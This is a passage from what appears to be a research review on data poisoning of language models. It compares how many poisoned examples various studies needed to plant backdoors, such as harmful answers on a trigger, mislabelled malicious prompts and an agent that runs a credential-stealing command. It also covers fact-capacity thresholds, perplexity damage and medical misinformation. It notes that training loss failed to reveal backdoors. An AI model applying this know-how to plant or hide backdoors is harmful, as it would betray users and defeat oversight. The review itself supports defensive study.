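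Souly and colleagues' warning about their Pythia formula also applies to these two, because many different functions would look alike over the range they studied. A computer search chose the formulas from combinations of addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms. The researchers also aimed to keep the simplest formula that fitted well and contained both the poison count and the dataset size. The Llama formula therefore contains *n* partly because they asked for it, although their Pythia formula has no such term. The formulas are useful summaries of results on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but poor evidence about a dataset of a billion.

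### Learning rate and the order of the data

The learning rate affected the required number of poison examples much more than dataset size did. OpenAI's service lets customers multiply its default rate, and Souly and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 when they compared dataset sizes. With 1,000 training examples, they needed 20 poison examples to pass 80% success at a multiplier of 16, and 90 at a multiplier of 1. A higher learning rate also reduced the number needed in the Llama runs. Each poison example moves the parameters further at a higher rate, so fewer are enough.

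More passes through the same data also strengthen the poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each. They added 100 poison examples that taught the model to label any text mentioning a certain name as positive. The model mislabelled 21.4% of negative test texts containing the name after two passes through the data, and 92.8% after ten. With ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate, it mislabelled 29.9%. The model learned its ordinary tasks much sooner than the poison.

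Where the poison appears in the training data also matters. Souly and colleagues usually shuffled it in at random, but they also tried putting all of it at the start or at the end. Shuffled poison worked best. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective because training on the harmless data that followed weakened the backdoor. Poison at the end worked about as well as shuffled poison if there were at least 100 examples, but 20 were not enough, even though 20 at the start had left some of the backdoor in place.

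This last result surprised the researchers, who had no good explanation for it. They suspect that training on harmless data first changes the model in some way that makes the poison harder to learn. In support of this, an attacker who placed the poison at the end needed fewer poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. This is the clearest case in their fine-tuning experiments where more clean data made the attack harder, and it depends on all the clean data coming first.

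Many developers lower the learning rate steadily during fine-tuning. With such a schedule, poisoned examples placed at the end of training had very little effect, because by then each step hardly changed the model. Poisoned examples shuffled among the clean ones were about as effective as they had been with a constant learning rate.

The success of shuffled poison also fits the earlier hypothesis about gradient steps. With batches of 32, twenty poison examples placed at random would fall into about 15 different batches in a dataset of 1,000 examples and 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The larger dataset only adds clean steps between the poisoned batches, about 156 on average instead of one or two, and the model apparently forgets little during those steps.

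### Three more studies of the poison count

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, tested whether poison needs to contain harmful answers. Each of their poison examples paired a harmful request and a one-word trigger with the answer "Sure". They fine-tuned Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, 5 to 250 of them poisoned. Somewhere between 20 and 50 poison examples, the models began to answer nearly every triggered request with "Sure". From about 50, the smaller model also went on to give harmful content in response to roughly 80% of triggered requests, compared with less than 15% without the trigger.

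The threshold was about the same for both models and all dataset sizes. However, Tan and colleagues also added one refusal for each poison example, so their study shares the earlier study's limitation and isn't an independent check on it.

Fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" at about 50 poison examples, but it ended its reply after that word. Its attack success rate was close to zero because only harmful content counted as success. If the word itself had counted, the rate would have been nearly perfect.

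In another experiment, they attached the trigger to harmless requests and removed all the harmful ones from the training data. It then took about 150 poison examples to make the models say "Sure" reliably, and the smaller Llama model produced harmful content in only about 20% of triggered cases. These changes made the poison resemble the rest of the data but also removed the refusals, so it isn't clear which effect increased the number of poison examples needed.

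*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found a lower threshold. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, which people can share separately. Lelle trained adapters that turned a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a filter for malicious prompts. The poisoned examples trained the filter to label a malicious prompt as harmless when the trigger came before it.

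With 546 clean examples, 10 poison examples had almost no effect, and 23 gave an average success rate of 92% over three runs. With 18 to 22 poison examples, the results varied widely from run to run. Lelle concludes that some malicious prompts make better poison than others. That may explain the variation, but each run also changed the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, and either could also have caused it. Lelle never varied the number of clean examples, so the study gives a threshold for 546 clean examples but doesn't show whether adding more would raise it.

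*SilentCall* reports the highest threshold, a minimum of 750 poison examples. It trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to work as an agent that runs computer commands. The poison taught the model to add a command that stole the user's credentials whenever the date in its instructions fell in a chosen year. The experiments used 25 to 3,181 poison examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and a run counted as successful if the agent ran the extra command in at least 90% of triggered tests. The minimum was still 750 even where poison made up 49% of the data.

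This is convincing evidence that a high poison share is not enough for an attack to succeed, but weaker evidence that an attack can succeed with a low share. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold and never exceeded 3,181 examples, so a run with 750 poison examples had a poison share of at least 19%. Every successful run was at or above that level. The researchers conclude that a larger clean corpus gives no protection, but to show this for corpora of ordinary size, they would have had to mix 1,000 poison examples into perhaps 100,000 clean ones.

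They also grouped their runs by poison share and found no steady trend, because runs at 35% to 45% succeeded less often than runs at 25% to 35%. But success generally rose with the share, from none of the 18 runs below 15% to all four above 65%. We'd expect this rise under either theory, since runs with more poison examples usually had a higher share too.

Success rates also depended heavily on chance. One set of four runs used 2,000 poison and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in random seed, yet the success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its data, was almost the same in all four, so a developer could not have used it to tell which runs had picked up the backdoor.

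### How clean data makes a backdoor more selective

Clean examples had a different effect in *SilentCall*, where they taught the agent when not to run the hidden command. In 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the agent ran the command on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. The same was true in only 7 of the 27 successful runs where poisoned examples did outnumber clean ones. With 795 clean examples, the typical successful agent ran the command on 94% of prompts without the trigger, which would be hard for a user to miss.

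Tan and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-3.5-turbo. When they kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and increased the dataset from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, the rate of harmful answers without the trigger fell from about 15% to nearly zero. In both studies, more clean data made the backdoor harder to notice.

The number-list backdoor of Clarke and colleagues is a more extreme case, because it needed clean data to form at all. In a further test, they kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share of poison, meaning examples from the German-speaking teacher. The rate of German answers was zero when the data was all clean or all poison, and it peaked at 59% when the poison share was 30%. Training on twenty times as many poison examples with no clean ones never raised the rate above 4%.

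The same pattern appeared when the poison showed the planted trait more openly. Training on 600 examples that linked a user's name to obsolete bird names made an 8-billion-parameter model write like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its answers to that user. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users raised this to 72%. The attack still needed a minimum number of poison examples. With a different model, 600 poison examples produced the 19th-century style in 77% of answers, but 100 in a dataset of the same total size produced it in only 8%.

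This effect is an exception to the rule that clean data makes little difference, but it doesn't support the older idea that clean data dilutes the poison.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

If larger models learn from less poison, greater model size might have hidden some of the effect of dilution in the pretraining results. The earliest evidence on whether they do is mixed. In Wan and colleagues' experiment with the positive labels, the 3-billion-parameter model had more than double the error rate of a 770-million-parameter one, and an 11-billion-parameter model was about as vulnerable as the 3-billion one. But when they tried to make the models fail at any task that mentioned the name, the smallest model's average score fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0.

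In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. One set of poisoned examples taught models to answer harmful requests, another to speak badly of a politician, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

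Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour from the same data. Google's Gemma 2 family was the exception and probably showed the reverse. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence suggestive but inconclusive for the insecure code, which was the only one of the three with a trigger. All their datasets were the same size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data.

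The more recent results on model size also conflict. Lelle found that 15 poison examples produced a 31% success rate in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues saw no clear difference between models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The German fine-tuning runs used the same model at every dataset size and showed almost no sign of dilution. Larger models probably need less poison for many behaviours, so it is reasonable to be concerned that this made up for dilution in the pretraining results. But if clean text without the trigger has the same effect in pretraining as in fine-tuning, the larger pretrained models had little dilution to make up for.

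### Why the thresholds differ so much

The table lists roughly how much poison each attack needed. The figure for harmful answers comes from the fitted Llama formula for a dataset of 1,000 examples.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Poison examples | Success | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label for malicious prompts | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 15 | 96% | almost 6 |
| Wrong label for malicious prompts | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 23 | 92% | almost 6 |
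| Harmful answers | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | about 30 | 80% | 1 |
| "Sure", then harmful content | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | about 50 | about 80% | 1 |
| Switch to German | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 | over 80% | 1 |
| Positive label for a name | Tk-Instruct, 3 billion | 100 | 93% | 10 |
| Hidden command by an agent | Qwen3, 4 billion | about 1,000 | at least 90% in many runs | 2 |

The counts differ by a factor of almost 70. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, because multiplying each count by the number of passes gives totals from about 30 to about 2,000, which is just as wide a range.

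The training settings also don't explain why the hidden command needed so much poison. Those runs used the same learning rate as Lelle and four times the rate of the Llama runs on harmful requests, which should have lowered the threshold. Lelle found that a small adapter can weaken a backdoor, with 25 poison examples giving 53% success at half the usual adapter size and 100% at the usual size, but the agent's adapters were four times the usual size. The stricter definition of success raises the threshold somewhat, since a run at 88.6% counted as a failure, but many runs fell far below the cutoff.

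The difficulty of the behaviour is a more likely reason. A filter only has to change one word. The Llama model could presumably already write the harmful answers and only had to stop refusing. The agent, by contrast, had to write the correct command for the user's task and also one exact command that it would never otherwise write.

The agent's trigger was also harder to learn. An invented phrase stands out, but all of the agent's training conversations contained a date, and each poison example was almost identical to a clean one from another year. Lelle offers some evidence that the choice of trigger matters. With 25 poison examples, the original trigger gave 100% success, while a longer one made of common words gave 79%. No study has tried the agent's behaviour with an easier trigger, so we can't tell how much of the threshold comes from the behaviour and how much from the trigger.

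The effect also depends on how the poison examples are labelled and how varied they are. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues with the positive labels, 100 mislabelled examples produced an error rate of 92.8%, while 100 correctly labelled ones, which a human checker would be less likely to remove, produced 55.6%. Variety made an even bigger difference when they tried to degrade the model's performance on every task. Spreading 756 poison examples over two training tasks lowered average scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost when they inserted the name. Spreading the same number over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

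## Two cases in which the share of the corpus matters: stored facts and general quality

In the backdoor experiments, the number of poison documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. Two other lines of research found that the share mattered more. In one, small models trained to memorise hundreds of thousands of invented biographies learned almost nothing when the biographies made up too small a share of the text, however often each one appeared. The other found that the harm poison does to a model's predictions of clean text depends on the poison's share of the corpus. A larger corpus can therefore protect against some kinds of poisoning even when none of the clean text contradicts the poison.

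### Learning biographies mixed with web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model learns from a small, fact-rich dataset mixed into a much larger amount of web text. They did not study poisoning, but their setup resembles it because a minority of documents carries information found nowhere else in the corpus.

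The researchers invented people with unique names and five attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A program chose every attribute at random and wrote it into a sentence. The order and wording of the sentences changed each time a biography came up in training. They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of more than a trillion tokens, and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test whether a model could recall a fact, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is", and accepted only an exact match. Random guessing would score 0.44% on average.

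One set of runs compares count and share directly. It used 70-million-parameter models trained on 320,000 biographies at three mixing ratios, where the mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that come from biographies. The length of training was adjusted so that each biography appeared about 400 times at every ratio.

| Share of biographies | Web text | Appearances of each biography | Accuracy |
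|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 billion tokens | about 400 | 87.1% |
| 40% | 19.2 billion tokens | about 400 | 39.7% |
| 20% | 51.2 billion tokens | about 400 | 0.5% |

With the count held fixed, training on 16 times as much web text reduced the model's recall from most of the facts to chance level. This is clear evidence of dilution, whereas the counting model predicts none. Competing documents can't explain the drop, because the web pages contained nothing about the invented people.

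### Sudden jumps in learning

Accuracy stayed near zero at low mixing ratios, then rose sharply. In runs of 32 billion tokens, the 70-million-parameter model scored below 1% at every ratio up to 25%. It reached 7% at a ratio of 30%, 40% at a ratio of 40%, and 58% at a ratio of 45%. Three random seeds gave nearly the same figures. A 410-million-parameter model learning 1.28 million biographies scored almost nothing at a ratio of 30% but reached 80% at a ratio of 40%.

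Model size had a similar effect. At a fixed mixing ratio, accuracy stayed near zero until the model reached a certain size, then quickly rose above 60%. This size was larger when the ratio was lower. Gu and colleagues also saw accuracy jump as the mixing ratio increased in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained these models on only 1 or 2 billion tokens and at most 20,000 biographies, so the evidence for larger models is weaker.

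Longer training did not make up for a low ratio in these experiments. With the ratio kept at 20%, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual amount. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and the model still scored close to zero. The 410-million-parameter model also learned almost nothing after four times the usual training, in which each biography appeared about 200 times.

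At low ratios, halving the ratio far more than doubled the training needed. If a fixed number of appearances were enough, the training needed would only have doubled. At a ratio of 25%, the 70-million-parameter model took more than twice as many steps to reach 40% accuracy as even an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios had predicted.

### How limited capacity creates a threshold

Gu and colleagues attribute the jumps to models' limited capacity. Training lowers the average error over all the text, so a model that can't store everything stores whatever lowers that average most. They compare this to the knapsack problem, in which someone with a bag of limited size packs the items with the most value for the space they take up.

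The 70-million-parameter model reached 87% accuracy at the highest ratio, so it had room for the biographies. A rough calculation also supports this. The researchers cite earlier work which found that models store about two bits of information per parameter, which gives this model a capacity of about 140 million bits. Given the number of possible dates, cities, universities, majors and employers, one person's five attributes take about 46 bits, so 320,000 people's take about 15 million. The biographies would have filled about a tenth of this capacity, but at a low ratio web text was a better use of that space.

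Let *r* be the share of biographies in the training text and *p* the frequency of any one fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the average loss by *r* × *p*. Every bit lowers the loss by the same amount because all the facts are equally common.

Web text gives diminishing returns, since some patterns are much more useful than others. Suppose the loss on web text falls with the capacity *M* spent on it according to a power law:

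web loss = constant + *A* × *M*^(−*α*)

One more bit spent on web text then lowers the average loss by (1 − *r*) × *A* × *α* × *M*^(−*α*−1), which shrinks as *M* grows. The biographies are worth storing only if

*r* × *p* > (1 − *r*) × *A* × *α* × *M*^(−*α*−1)

Below this threshold, all the capacity is best used for web text, and the model stores no biographies. Above it, any further capacity is best used for the biographies until the model has stored them all. A small change in the ratio or in model size can therefore greatly change how many biographies the model stores.

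The formula does not include the length of training because the theory describes a model that has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity. The theory leads to a rule about shares because what matters is how often a fact appears per token of text, regardless of its total number of appearances.

When *r* is small, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/*M*^(*α*+1). To test this, Gu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 10,000 biographies, some much more common than others, which together made up 1% of the text. They estimated *α* at 0.283 from how loss on web text fell with model size, so the predicted exponent was 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means that a model with ten times the parameters can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

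A similar relationship appeared in published models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with the page views of Wikipedia articles used as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in the training data. This evidence is less precise. An estimate of GPT-4's size based on the relationship had a 95% confidence interval of 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

Later theories have kept the idea that different kinds of text compete for capacity. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) assumes that subject areas share basic knowledge but very little rare, specialised knowledge. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the capacity used for each area does not grow in proportion to the model's total size, so results from a small model may poorly predict what a large one will store.

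### Fewer facts, shown more often

The formula suggests that removing part of a dataset could help a model that learns nothing from it. If fewer biographies make up the same share of the training text, each one appears more often, and *p* rises. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model at a ratio of 20%, starting from 1.28 million biographies.

| Biographies kept | Appearances of each | Accuracy |
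|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | about 50 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | about 80 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | about 90 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | about 100 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | about 200 | 23.5% |

The accuracy figures seem to cover all 1.28 million people, including those left out of training. If so, the model in the last row could hardly have scored above 25%, and it learned nearly all the biographies it was trained on. The threshold lies between the second and third rows, where removing another 80,000 biographies raised accuracy from about 1% to 40%.

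Shortening the text also worked. In an experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers added short restatements of the key facts while keeping the overall ratio at 10%. When the restatements were 10% of the original dataset's length, the model learned four times as many facts as it did without them. When they were 30%, it learned about 20 times as many.

The same amount of planted text can therefore succeed or fail depending on how many separate things it is meant to teach. An attacker who plants thousands of unrelated false facts may get none of them above the threshold. The backdoor experiments planted only one association at a time.

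### Does this contradict the backdoor experiments?

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, while a small model learned nothing from 3,000 appearances of a biography. This may be partly because the backdoor experiments never came near a capacity threshold. The 410-million-parameter model learned biographies that appeared once every 360 million tokens but not those that appeared once every 400 million. In the runs where Souly and colleagues changed only the size of the corpus, one of the 250 poison documents appeared every 24 to 96 million tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and every 80 to 320 million for the 2-billion-parameter model. Both models were larger than the one trained on biographies, and the poison appeared more often than that model needed to learn a biography.

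Much more clean text could still dilute the poison's effect. The predictions of the capacity theory and the count rule differ most for a small model trained on a very large corpus. If the model stays the same size, the capacity theory gives a fixed threshold frequency, so a corpus ten times as large would require ten times as many poison documents.

The two accounts nearly agree when the model and corpus grow together. Under compute-optimal training, the corpus grows in proportion to the model, so the frequency of a fixed number of documents falls as 1/*M*. The measured threshold frequency falls slightly faster, as 1/*M*^1.152, so the number of appearances needed would drop by about 30% for every tenfold increase in both model and corpus. We would therefore expect the near-constant count in the main pretraining runs under the capacity theory, if backdoors follow the same law as biographies.

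Backdoors may also have a much lower threshold. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, and each takes up capacity but helps the model predict only a few tokens. The gibberish backdoor is a single rule that improves the model's predictions over the long run of random tokens in every poison document, so learning it probably lowers the loss far more per bit stored. Nobody seems to have measured a backdoor's threshold in this way, so we can't say how much lower it might be.

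The number of facts can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when the model had to learn just one skill, such as calculating the slope of a line between two points or picking the largest of 30 numbers. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy on the second task after fewer than 3,500 different examples when the mathematical dataset containing them made up half of its training text, but it failed when the share was lower. A single planted behaviour could also have a threshold, especially if it is complicated. This might be one reason 250 documents could not teach agents to run an attacker's command.

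The biography experiments also give some evidence on whether larger batches would weaken poison. Gu and colleagues compared batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences, with the total amount of text held constant. Smaller batches gave slightly higher accuracy at the two higher ratios, but the pattern did not change. Batch size therefore seems to matter much less than how often a fact appears per token.

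### How poison affects predictions of clean text

General damage to a model also depends on the poison's share of the corpus. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan trained models of about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with one of two kinds of poison. Both kinds were conversations containing a trigger, with the assistant answering in random characters in one kind and in French in the other. The researchers studied how the models handled ordinary text without the trigger.

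For every poisoned model, they trained a clean one of the same design on the same number of tokens. They then compared how well the two predicted clean text that neither had seen, using the relative rise in perplexity:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If poison raises the perplexity from 20 to 21, for example, Δ is 0.05. Over the range of poison shares they tried, the rise roughly followed a power law,

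Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *ε* is the poison share in tokens. The constant *C* sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage falls as the poison share shrinks. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers. This was unexpected, because a standard argument about smooth functions gives an exponent of exactly 2.

### Why a smooth model gives an exponent of 2

The argument is easiest to follow for a model with one parameter, *x*. Suppose the loss on clean text has its minimum at *x* = 0 and rises on both sides like a bowl, as ½*hx*², where *h* is the curvature. The loss on poison has some slope *g* at that point, so training on poison would push *x* away from zero. With a poison share of *ε*, the training loss is approximately

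(1 − *ε*) × ½*hx*² + *ε* × *gx*

At the minimum of this mixture, the slope is zero:

(1 − *ε*) × *hx* + *ε* × *g* = 0, so *x* ≈ −*εg*/*h* when *ε* is small

The parameter moves in proportion to the poison share, just as it does in the formula that Koh and Liang used for the influence of single records. But the clean loss is flat at the bottom of the bowl, so a small movement costs very little. Putting the new value of *x* into the clean loss gives

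extra clean loss ≈ ½*h* × (*εg*/*h*)² = *ε*² × *g*²/(2*h*)

The damage is proportional to the square of the poison share. For small changes, the relative rise in perplexity is almost equal to the rise in loss, so Δ also has an exponent of 2. Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters, as long as the losses are smooth and the loss on clean data curves upwards in every direction.

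A model that stops training before it reaches the bottom of the bowl is still on a slope, where a small push has an effect proportional to *ε*, which adds a term with an exponent of 1. Some of this effect may come from the poison replacing clean text, since both models train on the same total number of tokens. Neither term has a fractional exponent, so the researchers had to look for something that breaks the smoothness assumption.

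### How heavy-tailed data gives fractional exponents

Their explanation is that the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare examples carry much of the information. In a language model, the loss would then be almost flat in many directions of parameter space. Training quickly settles the parameters in steep directions but takes far longer in flat ones. A run of limited length therefore leaves the flattest directions mostly unlearned, which has an effect similar to cutting off the tail of the data.

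Training for longer moves this cutoff, with two opposing effects. The model picks up more of the rare clean information, so the error left over from the cutoff shrinks. But the poison also gains influence, because in a nearly flat direction even a weak push moves the parameters a long way. Suppose the leftover error falls with training time *T* as *T*^(−*β*), while the movement caused by the poison grows as *ε* × *T*^*γ*. The two are equal when *T* is proportional to *ε*^(−1/(*β*+*γ*)), and at that point both are proportional to *ε*^(*β*/(*β*+*γ*)). The damage depends on the square of this quantity, so

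*a* = 2*β*/(*β* + *γ*)

The exponent is generally not a whole number, because the point of balance depends on the poison share. If *β* is very large, the tail hardly matters and the exponent returns to 2.

Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified regression model exactly and found that the exponent depends on the amount of data per parameter. For one moderately heavy tail, the damage is proportional to *ε* when data are plentiful and to the square root of *ε* when they are scarce. When data are plentiful, many clean examples affect every parameter and outweigh the poison, but when they are scarce, some parameters depend on only a few clean examples, so a single poison example can move them far. In that case, lowering the poison share reduces the number of parameters affected but not the harm to each.

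It is less certain that this model applies to real language models. The researchers measured the curvature of one language model with 168 million parameters and found many nearly flat directions, as the explanation requires. Several of their other assumptions have not yet been supported by experiments, and they present the theory as a plausible mechanism.

### What a larger corpus does to general damage

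With a fixed amount of poison, *m* tokens in a corpus of *n*, the power law becomes

Δ ≈ *C* × (*m*/*n*)^*a*

If *C* and *a* stay the same, making the corpus ten times as large divides the damage by 10^*a*.

| Exponent *a* | Damage left after a tenfold increase | Damage left after a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% |

A larger corpus reduces the damage in every row, though by very different amounts. Whatever the exponent, an attacker has to keep *m*/*n* constant to keep the damage constant, so ten times as much clean data requires ten times as much poison. General damage therefore follows the old expectation that clean data dilutes poison, unlike the gibberish backdoor.

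*C* and *a* both change with model size and training time. At the end of the planned training, both were higher for larger models. A higher *C* means more damage, but a higher *a* makes the damage fall faster as the poison share shrinks, so larger models could be damaged more than smaller ones at high poison shares and less at low ones. For example, if *C* doubled and *a* rose from 1 to 1.2, the damage to the larger model would be 26% higher at a poison share of 10%, but 20% lower at a share of 1%.

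The exponent also changes during training. According to the theory, it starts near 1 in all the models, then falls in smaller ones and rises in larger ones. This complicates the calculation above, because a model that makes one pass through ten times as much data also trains for longer, which gives the poison more time to take effect. In the regime that Halder and colleagues consider typical of small models early in training, the damage grows as *ε* × *T*^*γ*, with *γ* between 0 and 1. If *T* grows in proportion to *n* while *m* stays fixed, the damage falls as 1/*n*^(1−*γ*). With *γ* = 0.5, ten times as much data would cut the damage to about a third, rather than to the tenth given by the simple formula.

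The law may also fail at very low poison shares. The researchers deliberately used higher shares than most studies of targeted attacks, and they warn that the exponent could change if the share became small compared with the ratio of parameters to data. Their curves are therefore an unreliable way to calculate the general damage from 250 documents in hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Random noise in the training data

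General damage can be small. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. Four times as much noise did about five times as much damage, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 1.2, although the exact value can't be determined from two rounded figures.

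Ru and colleagues argue that the damage is small because random text and real text have no passages in common. The model can learn to make poor predictions after random text without changing what it predicts after real text. It would have more trouble separating real text from text that contradicts it on the same subjects.

Loss on clean text is also an imperfect measure of quality. The model trained with 20% random noise averaged 71.3% accuracy on four text-classification tasks, compared with 71.2% for the model trained without noise. A model trained with 5% noise from a narrower range of tokens predicted clean text better than the model trained with 5% ordinary noise, but it averaged only 69.8% on the same tasks. A model may therefore be damaged even if its loss on clean text rises little or not at all.

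Noise can occasionally ruin a training run, which no smooth power law would predict. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into clean documents and counted how often the loss shot up and failed to recover. They trained each model 20 times with different random seeds. None of the runs on clean data failed, but a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs when noise made up 5% of the tokens. More noise and more layers made failure more likely, while making a model wider had little effect. The noise in these tests came from a set of five tokens, which had proved the most disruptive kind.

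Even this sort of failure depends on the share of the corpus that is poisoned, and the shares involved are very large for an attacker. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 5% is 13 billion tokens, or about 7.7 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

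## False claims and brand preferences planted through public web pages

An attacker who wants a chatbot to spread a false medical claim or recommend a certain brand has to plant text that changes its answers to ordinary questions, because users would never type a secret trigger. The corpus usually contains true text on the same subjects, so a larger corpus should protect better against this kind of poisoning than against a triggered backdoor, provided that the amount of true text grows too.

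That condition often fails. Some subjects have few competing documents however large the corpus is. The poison count can also grow with the corpus, because real attackers have to plant their text on public web pages and wait for a crawler to collect it. Most of what they plant never reaches a model, but automated posting may be cheap enough for them to compensate by posting more.

### Medical misinformation in a general corpus

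In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* on false medical claims. They used AI to write 150,000 articles containing such claims within 24 hours, then substituted them for small parts of the Pile, a widely used training corpus, before training. The Pile includes articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, so it also contained accurate text on the same subjects.

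Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* describes an attack that replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, a poison share of 0.001%. The attack used 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which cost $5 to generate, and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* gives rates rather than increases. Over 10% of answers contained wrong information at a poison share of 0.01%, and over 7% were harmful at 0.001%.

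Cutting the poison to a tenth lowered the rate of bad answers by only about a third. But even a clean model gives some bad medical answers, so the part of the rate caused by the poison probably fell by more than a third. We also can't tell the effect of the poison count from the effect of the poison share, since both fell together.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for a corpus 20 times as large, so the estimate assumes that the attacker must keep the poisoned share of the corpus constant. They did not train a model to check this. Even if the attacker does need 40,000 articles, producing them would cost less than $100, so dilution is a weak defence.

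The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the open-source benchmarks that researchers use to test medical models. NYU Langone, the team's hospital system, describes this as unexpected. A likely reason is that the benchmarks cover all of medicine, so a model that has learned false claims about vaccines can still answer nearly every question correctly. Many of the benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, while the harm appeared in text the models wrote.

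Exam scores can also hide weaknesses in models that nobody has poisoned. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on more than 2,400 real patient cases in which the best language model's diagnoses were 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate than doctors', even though such models do well on medical exams. Alber and colleagues had more success with a program that compared a model's output with a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

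### How much true text a false claim has to compete with

A poison share of 0.001% understates how much of the relevant text was false. If 0.01% of the Pile were about vaccines, for instance, the model would have trained on about 10 million tokens on the subject, and one million tokens of misinformation would have been about a tenth of that.

Chinese state media are a real example of this difference. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training corpus, for text that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of them. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate was as high as 24%. State media articles could affect a model in a similar way to poisoning, even if they weren't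 written for that purpose.

To test that effect, Waight and colleagues further pretrained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on these articles. After 6,400 documents, when asked questions in Chinese, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. However, the articles came after the original training, with no other new text mixed in. The same 6,400 documents might have much less effect if they were scattered through a corpus of 2 trillion tokens.

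Training does not filter out a false claim just because it is false. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) describes models trained from scratch on maths problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed one false rule and were as common as the correct ones, models with up to 3 billion parameters gave the two about equal probability. The model preferred false solutions in 72% of comparisons when they made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of comparisons when they made up 80%.

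Random errors were less effective than consistent ones. An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, against 41% for all the errors combined, even though correct and incorrect solutions were equally common. An attacker who repeats one consistent falsehood should therefore do better than one who plants conflicting stories. However, the experiments used small models and mostly maths problems, and the models favoured the truth over one false rule of a different kind, so the result may not fully apply to claims about vaccines or politicians.

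Still, it supports the counting model's prediction that competing documents dilute a false claim. But the attacker may not need a majority, because in medicine even a few more harmful answers in every hundred would be serious.

How well the model has already learned the truth also matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to test how firmly they could be implanted. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents that presented the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to mention the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

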